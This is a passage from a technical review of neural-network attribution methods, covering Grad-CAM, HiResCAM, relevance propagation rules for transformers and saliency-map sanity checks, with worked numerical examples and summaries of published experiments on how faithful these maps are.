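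The ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, which removes the evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative areas probably belong to other objects in the picture. They tested the choice on the ImageNet localization task, where an answer is correct only if both the class and the box around the object are right. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects, but it is weak evidence about how the network reached its score. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a second map, which shows regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class.

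Grad-CAM scales every map that is not blank to run from 0 to 1, however low the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one below 10⁻¹⁶. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still fell on the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, and features that support "tiger cat" may well have survived in the last convolutional layer. But someone who saw only that map could not tell that the network had given "tiger cat" almost no probability.

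Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid of scores to the size of the image. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers 256 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest this is why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. In the stroke classifier, both active cells score 2, so enlarging the grid gives all three pixels of the column the same score, even though the centre pixel affects both cells. A variant called Guided Grad-CAM restores detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a pixel-level gradient map. Plain Grad-CAM passes the test of randomizing the network's weights, but Guided Grad-CAM's maps can still look convincing when the weights are random.

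### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's remedy for the averaging problem is to leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then sums over the feature maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

In the two-by-two example, this gives the true contributions of 8, −4, 0 and 0. The usual display step then applies a ReLU, which hides the −4 but leaves the peak in the right place. The formula is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. In a ReLU network, it therefore gives the same scores as an LRP-0 pass that stops at those maps.

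When a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM is guaranteed to show how much each position adds to the class score. In these networks, the class score is a weighted sum of activations plus a bias, and the gradient for each activation is its weight. HiResCAM's score for a position is therefore exactly the sum of the weighted activations there. Because this last step is linear, the scores also correctly predict how much the class score would change if the activations at any group of positions were set to zero. They may not predict the effect of changing pixels.

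HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to earlier layers or to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. It holds in networks with global average pooling, but there HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map. HiResCAM therefore has a provable advantage only in networks with one fully connected layer and no global average pooling. Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to get such networks for their experiments.

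They trained both on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, which cover 20 kinds of object, and measured the distance between each method's maps and the true contributions. For HiResCAM the distance was always zero, as the proof guarantees. For Grad-CAM the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, so the averaging altered the maps of trained networks.

Grad-CAM's maps misrepresented these networks' calculations but looked more plausible than HiResCAM's. They overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, scoring 31.8 against 29.1 on the ResNet and 29.4 against 28.9 on the DenseNet, where 100 is a perfect match. Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of maps to 42 online workers without telling them which method had produced which. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's maps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they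 chose Grad-CAM's map as the more focused one in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%.

A plausible map can hide a fault in the network. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant in a picture that the network had labelled "potted plant", while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the scene had also raised the score. An implausible map can also suggest a fault that the network doesn't have. On two chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for abnormalities of the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

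None of this proves that HiResCAM's maps predict the effect of changing an image better than Grad-CAM's do. Grad-CAM outperformed HiResCAM in a 2026 comparison on breast MRI, which a later section describes.

### Highlighting pixels that cannot matter

A clearer test is to build a network that cannot use part of the image. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) trained a network similar to VGG-16 with every weight from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps fixed at zero, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

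They then made 200 test pictures, each with two animals of the same kind, one of them in the strip that the network could not use. Half were spliced photographs and half came from an image generator. Grad-CAM highlighted the strip in both sets. The strip held about 22% of the map's magnitude, measured by the square root of the sum of squared scores. The correct figure is zero, and a uniform map would put 49% there on this measure, so the error was moderate. Six related methods put between 18% and 56% there. HiResCAM put none there, because the gradient is zero at every blocked position.

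Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the effect occurs in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters. Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image is not black, even in the half that the network cannot use. The ReLU is part of the reason. With random weights, the sum in step 4 is as likely to be negative as positive, so removing the negative values leaves a positive average. We can infer little about trained networks from the theorem alone, but the experiment shows that training does not remove the problem.

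HiResCAM's maps had the opposite error. After enlargement, they were blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although the network could use more than half of that area. The 9 blocked rows are 64% of the grid, but the cells just above them take input from pixels much lower in the image. Enlarging the grid assigns each cell's score to the pixels at the same position in the image, so the map can be wrong about which pixels the network used even when every cell's score is exact.

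### The original test of faithfulness

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether Grad-CAM agreed with the effect of hiding parts of an image. They masked one patch at a time, recorded the change in the class score, and compared the ranking of the patches with their ranking in the relevance map. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. Over 2,510 PASCAL photographs, the average correlations were:

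| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP (an earlier backward-pass method) | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

The Grad-CAM paper concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods, but its table shows only that Grad-CAM outperformed three earlier ones. Even the comparison with CAM is uncertain, because CAM requires modifying and retraining the network, so its maps explained a different model.

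A rank correlation of 0.254 is weak. Its square is about 0.06, so one ranking accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. A reader could not use such a map to predict with any confidence which of two patches matters more. But masking is an imperfect standard, because even a correct division of the score need not match the effects of removing patches. The test therefore gives some evidence that Grad-CAM's maps are related to what the network uses, but it does not establish that they are faithful.

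Later work has not settled the matter. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran a similar test on 13 methods and eight networks, changing sets of 224 pixels at a time. Every average correlation lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the test did not distinguish the methods. Grad-CAM scored only 0.016 on ResNet-50, even though its grid exactly matches the positive contributions in that network, which uses global average pooling. The low score probably reflects a weakness in the test more than a flaw in the map, because each change covered less than half a percent of the image.

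### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers repeatedly mix information between tokens. In the standard design, the classifier uses only the class token, an extra token that does not correspond to any patch.

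*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how people adapt the method. They take the tokens at some point in the network, drop the class token, and arrange the rest in a grid by patch position. The standard model ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid. The first number in every token forms one feature map, the second forms another, and so on, and the usual formulas are then applied to these maps.

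The last layer, the usual choice in a convolutional network, does not work here. The classifier uses only the class token, so the final patch tokens have no effect on the score, their gradients are zero, and the map is blank. Nishankar and colleagues instead used the normalized input to the last block of layers, as a popular software library does. This is the last stage at which attention can pass information from the patches to the class token.

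Other versions take the weights αₖ from the class token's gradient instead of averaging over the patches, or treat the attention weights themselves as feature maps. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible versions for a single ViT-B/16. When they tried a range of these on one photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. The name "Grad-CAM" therefore does not specify a particular map for a transformer, and researchers can pick the version that looks best, deliberately or not. Few papers give enough detail to rule this out. Of 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that had made one. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks.

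Arranging tokens in a grid also assumes that each token still describes its own patch, although attention may have filled it with information from anywhere in the image. How much this matters depends on the network's design. Nishankar and colleagues measured how often a map's highest point fell inside a box around the object, where a random point would fall 61% of the time. Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the box for 98% of images on ResNet-50 and 93% on ViT-B/16, but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. The low figure is unlikely to be due to EfficientViT-B2 relying on the background, because when they covered parts of the image, the spot that lowered its output most was inside the box for 88% of images.

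## What changes when relevance is propagated through a transformer?

The LRP rules for ordinary layers divide a sum among its terms. A transformer also multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and there is no obvious way to divide a product between its factors. The two main solutions are CP-LRP, which gives all the relevance to one factor, and AttnLRP, which gives half to each. They can produce different maps of the same model, and which one looks more faithful depends on how the experimenter removes parts of the input.

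### Attention multiplies two things that depend on the input

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In an attention layer, trained weights turn each token's vector into three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer computes a matching score between that token's query and the key of every token it can draw on. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The softmax converts these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each token's value by its attention weight and adds up the results to get the output.

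Suppose a token attends to two others, with matching scores of 1.1 and 0. The softmax gives them attention weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are the single numbers 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 3 + 2 = 5.

Attention computes a weighted sum, as an ordinary layer does, but its weights change with the input instead of being fixed by training. Token 1 affects the output through its value, which is what it passes on, and through its key, which helps determine how much gets through. Its attention weight times its value is 3, and this product would be zero if either factor were zero, so the whole 3 could arguably be assigned to either one.

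Some early versions of LRP for transformers assigned the full relevance to both factors in a multiplication, treating each in turn as the constant. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove that this doubles the total relevance at every multiplication of this kind, which violates conservation.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Let Aᵢ be the attention weight of token i, vᵢ its value, zᵢ its matching score and o the output. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which Ameen Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants:

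R(vᵢ) = (Aᵢvᵢ / o) × R(o)

This is LRP-0 with attention weights in place of trained ones. The values receive everything, and the queries and keys receive nothing.

AttnLRP divides each product equally between its factors and then continues through the softmax:

R(vᵢ) = R(Aᵢ) = ½ × (Aᵢvᵢ / o) × R(o)

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ × Σₖ R(Aₖ))

Each matching score passes half its relevance to the query and half to the key. Achtibat and colleagues derive this equal split from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Setting any factor to zero makes the whole product zero, so the N factors are interchangeable and each gets 1/N of the relevance. In a full layer, a value or an attention weight appears in several products, and its relevance is the sum of its shares. The softmax formula comes from a linear approximation at the current matching scores.

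For the two-token example, with a relevance of 5 at the output, the scores are:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP, value | 3 | 2 |
| AttnLRP, value | 1.5 | 1 |
| AttnLRP, matching score | −0.41 | 0 |
| Removal effect (value set to zero, attention weights unchanged) | 3 | 2 |
| Removal effect (token masked) | −3 | 1 |

CP-LRP exactly matches the effect of setting a value to zero. But masking token 1, so that the layer cannot use it, shifts all the attention to token 2 and raises the output from 5 to 8. CP-LRP misses this because it ignores changes in the attention weights. AttnLRP's −0.41 has the correct sign but is far too small to make token 1's total negative. The linear approximation is accurate only for small changes in the matching scores, and masking a token changes them a lot.

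AttnLRP also loses relevance at the softmax. The values and matching scores in the example receive only 2.09 points out of 5, and the constant term of the linear approximation absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax should have such a term, because it produces equal, non-zero weights even when every matching score is zero. They also tried two rules that enforce conservation at the softmax. On the language model LLaMA 2-7B, these rules produced relevance scores as large as 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's and CP-LRP's stayed between −4 and 4. The two rules can assign relevance to a matching score of zero, and the next step then divides by a number close to zero.

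CP-LRP and AttnLRP use the same rule for normalization layers, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size. Doubling the vector barely changes the result, so a linear approximation would assign almost no relevance to the input. Both methods avoid this by treating the scaling factor as a constant.

### The evidence for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues' main objection to CP-LRP is that it cannot assign relevance to queries and keys, so it leaves out why a token received attention. In 2024, they tested whether including queries and keys made the maps more faithful. They removed tokens or image patches in order of relevance, and measured how much further the model's score fell when they removed the most relevant parts first than when they removed the least relevant first. On LLaMA 2-7B, AttnLRP, which includes queries and keys, scored 2.50 for classifying film reviews and 10.93 for predicting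 the next word of Wikipedia articles, compared with 1.72 and 7.85 for CP-LRP.

On the image model ViT-B/16, AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP nearly disappeared when both used the gamma rule in the ordinary layers, with scores of 6.19 and 6.06. CP-LRP scored only 2.53 with the epsilon rule in those layers, so the choice of rule there mattered much more than the treatment of attention. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed is a priority.

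AttnLRP and CP-LRP differed most when the language model Mixtral 8x7B answered questions about a text passage. The most relevant token was part of the correct answer in 96% of cases under AttnLRP, against 50% under CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute part of Mixtral's larger gap to its use of softmaxes and multiplications outside its attention layers as well as within them. They present these results as a test of plausibility, since a model may also rely on words outside the answer.

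Both conventions remain in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a 2026 method that holds attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. *HiLRP* (2026) reduces many kinds of attention to four types of operation, and its basic rule for products still splits relevance equally.

### The order of multiplication changes the map

Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks with identical outputs get identical maps, a property called implementation invariance. Earlier work had shown that LRP violates this requirement when networks arrange their ReLUs differently, or when one keeps a normalization step separate and another merges it into the neighbouring layer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proved that AttnLRP's equal split violates it too.

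Their proof uses the product y = x₁x₂x₃, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and an output of 24. A network can compute this in either of two orders:

- With (x₁x₂)x₃, the last multiplication gives 12 points to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂. That 12 splits again, so the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12.
- With x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ receives 12 and the other two share the remaining 12, so the inputs receive 12, 6 and 6.

The output and gradients are the same in both cases. Each input has a removal effect of 24, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. Under AttnLRP's general rule, multiplying all three numbers in a single step would give each of them 8 points. The function therefore has at least three AttnLRP maps. None of them can match the removal effects, because those add up to 72 and the relevance can only add up to 24.

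Here, an input gets twice as much relevance just because it enters at the last multiplication, although it matters no more to the result. Someone who wants a map of the network's steps might still expect different steps to produce different maps, but this difference doesn't help a reader understand the steps.

You et al. then tested whether the same thing happens in a trained network. They used a small attention model without a softmax, so they could multiply the queries, keys and values in either order, as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). (Kᵀ is the key matrix with its rows and columns swapped.) The two versions had identical weights and computed the same function, classifying handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. However, the correlation between their AttnLRP maps was 0.79.

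Neither version's AttnLRP map agreed with the effects of setting single pixels to zero (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave both versions the same map, but its correlation with those effects was −0.37. Implementation invariance therefore doesn't guarantee that a map predicts the effect of removing a pixel.

In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so they can't be reordered this way. The experiment shows that AttnLRP scores partly depend on the order of a network's calculations, but it does not measure how much this distorts the maps of standard transformers.

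### Two tests of faithfulness disagree

You and colleagues also compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model from 2018. They used two versions, one trained to classify single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) and the other whole reviews (IMDB). They masked each token in turn, measured the change in the class score, and correlated these changes with the relevance map.

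They also removed tokens cumulatively, in order of relevance. The "removal gap" in the table is the average class score when the least relevant tokens go first, minus the average when the most relevant go first. A larger gap means the map better separates tokens that matter from those that don't. In the top row, the removal effects themselves are used as the map.

| Map | SST: correlation with removal effects | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with removal effects | IMDB: removal gap |
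|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effects | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with the removal effects, while AttnLRP has a slightly larger removal gap. AttnLRP's larger gap comes entirely from removing the most relevant tokens first, which lowers the average score to 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP does better when the least relevant tokens are removed first.

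The paper's introduction describes CP-LRP as generally behind on cumulative removal, but CP-LRP leads on every measure on IMDB. Achtibat and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on IMDB with LLaMA 2-7B, so the better method for cumulative removal seems to depend on the model as well.

The two tests can disagree because the correlation depends on the sizes of the scores, whereas cumulative removal uses only their order. For example, a map can rank the tokens well and still give one of them ten times too much relevance.

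The tests also differ in how much they remove. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive classification, like the two inputs in Shrikumar and colleagues' network. Removing either word alone then has almost no effect on the score. A map that gives both words high relevance will correlate poorly with these single-word effects, but it will do well under cumulative removal because both words are removed early and the score falls sharply.

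Such redundancy may explain the top row of the table. On IMDB, where reviews are long, ranking tokens by the effect of removing each one alone gives less than half the removal gap of either LRP method. You et al. treat these single-token effects as the reference that a good map should approximate, yet they predict the results of cumulative removal worse than the maps they are used to evaluate. No single standard of faithfulness would settle the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. As in Madsen et al.'s definition, a map has to be judged against a stated family of interventions, and masking one token belongs to a different family from masking the top twenty.

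Despite the disagreement, a change in method can improve results on both tests. You and colleagues also combined the methods, using CP-LRP's treatment of attention in some layers and AttnLRP's in the rest. On SST, using AttnLRP's in only the first two layers gave a correlation of 0.53 and a removal gap of 0.95, better than either method alone on both measures.

They conclude from these mixtures that propagating relevance through the softmax does the most harm in middle and late layers. The SST results support this, since switching to CP-LRP in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching in the first six raised it only to 0.29. On IMDB, however, switching in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from switching in the first seven to nine.

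You et al. propose two explanations for the softmax's effect. The softmax gives every token some weight even when all matching scores are equal, and LRP may treat this default weight as evidence from the input. When the scores are large but similar, a linear approximation can miss the large change caused by removing a token, as in the two-token example. However, switching to CP-LRP also stops splitting relevance equally between attention weights and values, so the experiment cannot separate the softmax's effect from that of the split.

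They also acknowledge that their evidence comes from a toy product, one small attention model and BERT, and that they did not compare all the available propagation rules. They note that masking tokens may give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, which would make the removal effects unreliable. They suggest treating a whole attention block as one operation, so that its internal order of multiplication no longer affects the map, but they have not tested this.

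### Relevance for a token's position

Both methods leave out another input to a transformer, the position of each token. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so transformers add position information. Some add a position vector to each token's vector at the start, while many newer language models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods never assign relevance to this information.

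PA-LRP treats a token and its position as separate inputs. If a model adds position vector P to token vector E, each entry of P receives the share P / (P + E) of the relevance, as in the epsilon rule. If a model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, PA-LRP collects relevance for the rotation at every layer. In three sizes of the image transformer DeiT, position accounted for between 9% and 22% of all relevance. If a model's output depends only on position, the older rules give every token a relevance of zero.

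Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP by masking parts of the input in order of relevance. When LLaMA 3-8B answered multiple-choice questions, PA-LRP, which includes position, reduced their error measure by about 8%, from 66.4 to 61.3. The reduction was only about 3% for next-word prediction. On the DeiT models, PA-LRP was consistently better at identifying patches the model didn't need. When the most relevant patches were masked first, it was worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

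PA-LRP's final map adds the position's relevance to the token's own and drops negative contributions. The map therefore may not sum to the class score, and it doesn't show whether a highlighted word mattered for its meaning or its position. The separate token and position scores preserve that distinction, which would matter for any rule about order, such as "the first name mentioned is the buyer".

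### Rules for arbitrary operations

Researchers have had to write new LRP code for each new kind of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which instead has one rule for each basic operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, and applies it wherever that operation occurs. Software for training networks already records these operations to compute gradients, but it doesn't always save the numbers LRP needs. For c = a + b, the gradient is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't need to store a and b. When numbers are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the step until it has recovered them from further down the network.

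The program had rules for 47 operations and covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models, including language, image and audio models. On the convolutional network VGG-16, its removal gap was 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP program. On ViT-B/16, it tied with AttnLRP at 1.46, but Lee and Millan Arias had configured the program to behave like AttnLRP and to skip the softmax. The tie therefore shows that a general program can reproduce a specialized one, but it is not independent evidence for the rules.

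Automation makes LRP easier to apply, but somebody still has to choose each rule. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the terms. If 5 and −3 add up to 2, and the sum has a relevance of 2, the terms receive 1.25 and 0.75. The −3 gets positive relevance although it lowered the sum, the same fault Bach and colleagues illustrated with absolute values in 2015. Covering 99.92% of a model's operations lets the program produce a map, but it isn't evidence that the map is faithful.

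### Scoring internal components

LRP assigns relevance to every activation between the output and the input, so researchers can also use it to find important components inside a model. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues tested this on Phi-1.5, a small language model that continued "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". They used relevance scores to find a neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. The pair of neurons can therefore steer the output, but one example with two simultaneous changes is not enough to judge how accurate the relevance scores were.

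Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, carried out a systematic test. Their standard was activation patching, which runs a model on two related prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures the change in output. This requires a separate run for every component. A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates the change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP, equal to the component's relevance divided by its activation:

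estimated effect = (activation in second run − activation in first run) × ρ

The test used 100 pairs of prompts based on sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a drink to A", with the two names swapped in the second prompt. The model had to predict the final name. Across eight language models and three types of component, RelP's estimates correlated better with activation patching than the gradient's did in 23 of 24 comparisons. The largest improvement was in the fully connected layers of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 with the gradient to 0.956 with RelP. Correlations were much weaker for the largest model, Qwen2-7B, ranging from 0.55 to 0.62.

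These numbers are strong evidence that LRP coefficients can predict the effects of an intervention. They don't help decide between CP-LRP and AttnLRP, because the experiments used no special rule for attention. The gains came from the treatment of normalization, activation functions and, in some models, multiplications outside attention. RelP also needs a second prompt that differs from the first in a known way, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it only on single-token predictions. Its high correlations therefore apply to swapping two names in a fixed sentence, and may not hold for deleting a word or for free-form text.

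## Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

Training a network changes only its weights and biases. If they are replaced with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, so a relevance map that stays the same afterwards cannot show what the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while two methods known for sharp, convincing maps failed. Later work found a similar fault in LRP's positive-only rule, which gives almost the same map for every class in a deep network.

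### The randomization tests

The first test compares a trained network's map with the map from the same network after some or all of its weights are randomized. In the "cascading" version, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, recomputing the map at each step. In the "independent" version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They tested Inception v3 (an ImageNet classifier, randomized in 17 steps) and small networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing.

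The second test randomizes the training data by shuffling the image labels, then trains a new network until it gives the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. This network has memorized its examples and does no better than chance on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how images relate to labels.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways: rank correlation of the signed scores, rank correlation of their absolute values, a comparison of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The average similarity between real maps and random noise was below 0.005 on all four measures, so a high value was not an artifact of the measure.

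The clearest failure was Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. Its maps reportedly did not change however much of the network was random, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM's maps, which incorporate them. For one network, which estimated children's bone age from X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

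These results overstated the failure. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that a bug in the code had kept both methods' maps unchanged even when the early layers were random. In their own experiments, Guided Backpropagation's maps still did not change when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16. The last layer computes the class score, so this result is enough to disqualify the method as an explanation of that score.

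For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored but fell to zero almost at once when they were included. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About: Local Explanation Methods*, replied that ignoring the signs was one reason these methods had seemed insensitive. The objection is fair, since a pixel that switches from evidence for a class to evidence against it now means the opposite. But a heatmap drawn without signs can still look right when the network is random.

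Grad-CAM passed the test and its maps visibly changed, but on Inception v3 their SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of the two methods that failed.

### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It has no training and no access to the network, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some relevance maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Because objects have outlines, an edge detector often marks what a person would consider relevant, so its picture of a bird could be mistaken for an explanation of the label "bird".

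They also showed why edges can appear in the map of an untrained network. Suppose a network slides one 3-by-3 filter with random weights over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active positions. In a uniform area, the nearby positions are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient is different and the outline shows up in the map.

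Multiplying by the input adds more of the image's structure to the map. The background of a handwritten digit is zero, so gradient times input is also zero there, whatever the weights. The digit's shape is therefore visible even if the gradient is pure noise. This also applies to LRP-0 wherever it equals gradient times input, so a recognisable digit in an LRP-0 map is not evidence that the network recognised it.

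### Why some LRP maps barely change with the class

Sixt and colleagues extended the tests to LRP and related methods. Besides randomizing weights, they kept the trained network unchanged and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. On 200 ImageNet images, some methods, including LRP's positive-only rule, gave almost identical maps for the two classes, with SSIM very close to 1. The others, including LRP-0, scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

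In one example, the positive-only rule produced nearly identical maps for VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" scores on the same photograph. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the measured difference was 0.000371. Someone who saw only the "Persian cat" map could have mistaken it for evidence specific to the cat score.

The two-input network from the section on LRP can show the same effect. It has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, hidden neurons h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and an output y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5. Suppose it has a second output, y₂ = h₁ − h₂ = 2.

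| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, explaining y | 0 | 5 |
| LRP-0, explaining y₂ | −1 | 3 |
| Positive-only rule, explaining y | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Positive-only rule, explaining y₂ | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Removal effect on y | 1 | 5 |
| Removal effect on y₂ | 0 | 3 |

The positive-only rule gives x₁ a third of the relevance and x₂ two thirds for both outputs, so the two heatmaps would be identical after scaling. But setting x₁ to zero lowers y by 1 and leaves y₂ unchanged, because h₁ and h₂ both fall by 1 and the changes cancel in y₂.

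The maps match here because only h₁ contributes positively to either output. A third output, h₁ + h₂, would have a different map, with half the relevance on each input. However, maps can differ only within a limited range, which shrinks with depth. Under the positive-only rule, h₁ always passes one third of its relevance to x₁, and h₂ passes all of its relevance to x₁. Every map is a mixture of these two patterns, so x₁'s share must lie between 1/3 and 1.

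Suppose another layer of two neurons sits between the hidden neurons and the outputs. The first passes three quarters of its relevance to h₁ and one quarter to h₂, and the second does the reverse. The share of x₁ is then 1/2 for the first neuron and 5/6 for the second, so the range of possible shares is half as wide as before. Each further such layer halves it again. After ten of them, the choice of output changes the share of x₁ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

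Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this. The shares that one layer passes to the next form a matrix, which has no negative entries under the positive-only rule. The backward pass multiplies these matrices together. A long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same fixed vector. The relevance at the output can then change the size or sign of the map, but not its pattern.

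The theorem requires that the matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. The second condition means that no two neurons have entirely separate inputs. Distant neurons in a convolutional layer do have separate inputs, so the pattern at first becomes fixed only within each area of the image.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how quickly the effect appears in real networks. They propagated two random relevance vectors down from a high layer and compared their directions, with an alignment of 1 meaning they point the same way. For the positive-only rule, the median alignment exceeded 0.999999 even in a network with six layers. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

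LRP-0 does not converge because it allows negative shares. In the two-input network, it gives x₁ a share of 0 for y and −1/2 for y₂, both outside the range from 1/3 to 1. DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method for comparing activations with those for a reference input, does not converge for a related reason. It keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance but lets each affect the other, since negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged.

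They suggest that people missed the problem partly because no one knows what the correct map is, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. Most pictures in the standard image collections also show only one kind of object, so users had little reason to compare classes.

### Do mixed LRP rules pass?

Kohlbrenner and colleagues' composite was partly a response to this problem. Sixt and colleagues tested a version with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. When they randomized the weights of VGG-16, the maps changed, but mainly in how strongly broad areas of the image were marked. Convergence began as soon as relevance reached the convolutional layers.

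The composite can therefore move relevance from the cat to the dog, but the fine detail within each animal depends little on the class. On ResNet-50, the composite did not separate the classes even at the coarse level. That network has only one fully connected layer, and its average pooling sends the same gradient to every position in the last feature maps. A composite that separates classes on one network may not do so on another.

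Another remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. The result looks more specific to the chosen class, but Sixt and colleagues argue that the underlying problem remains, because the two maps are nearly identical and the subtraction only magnifies the small difference between them.

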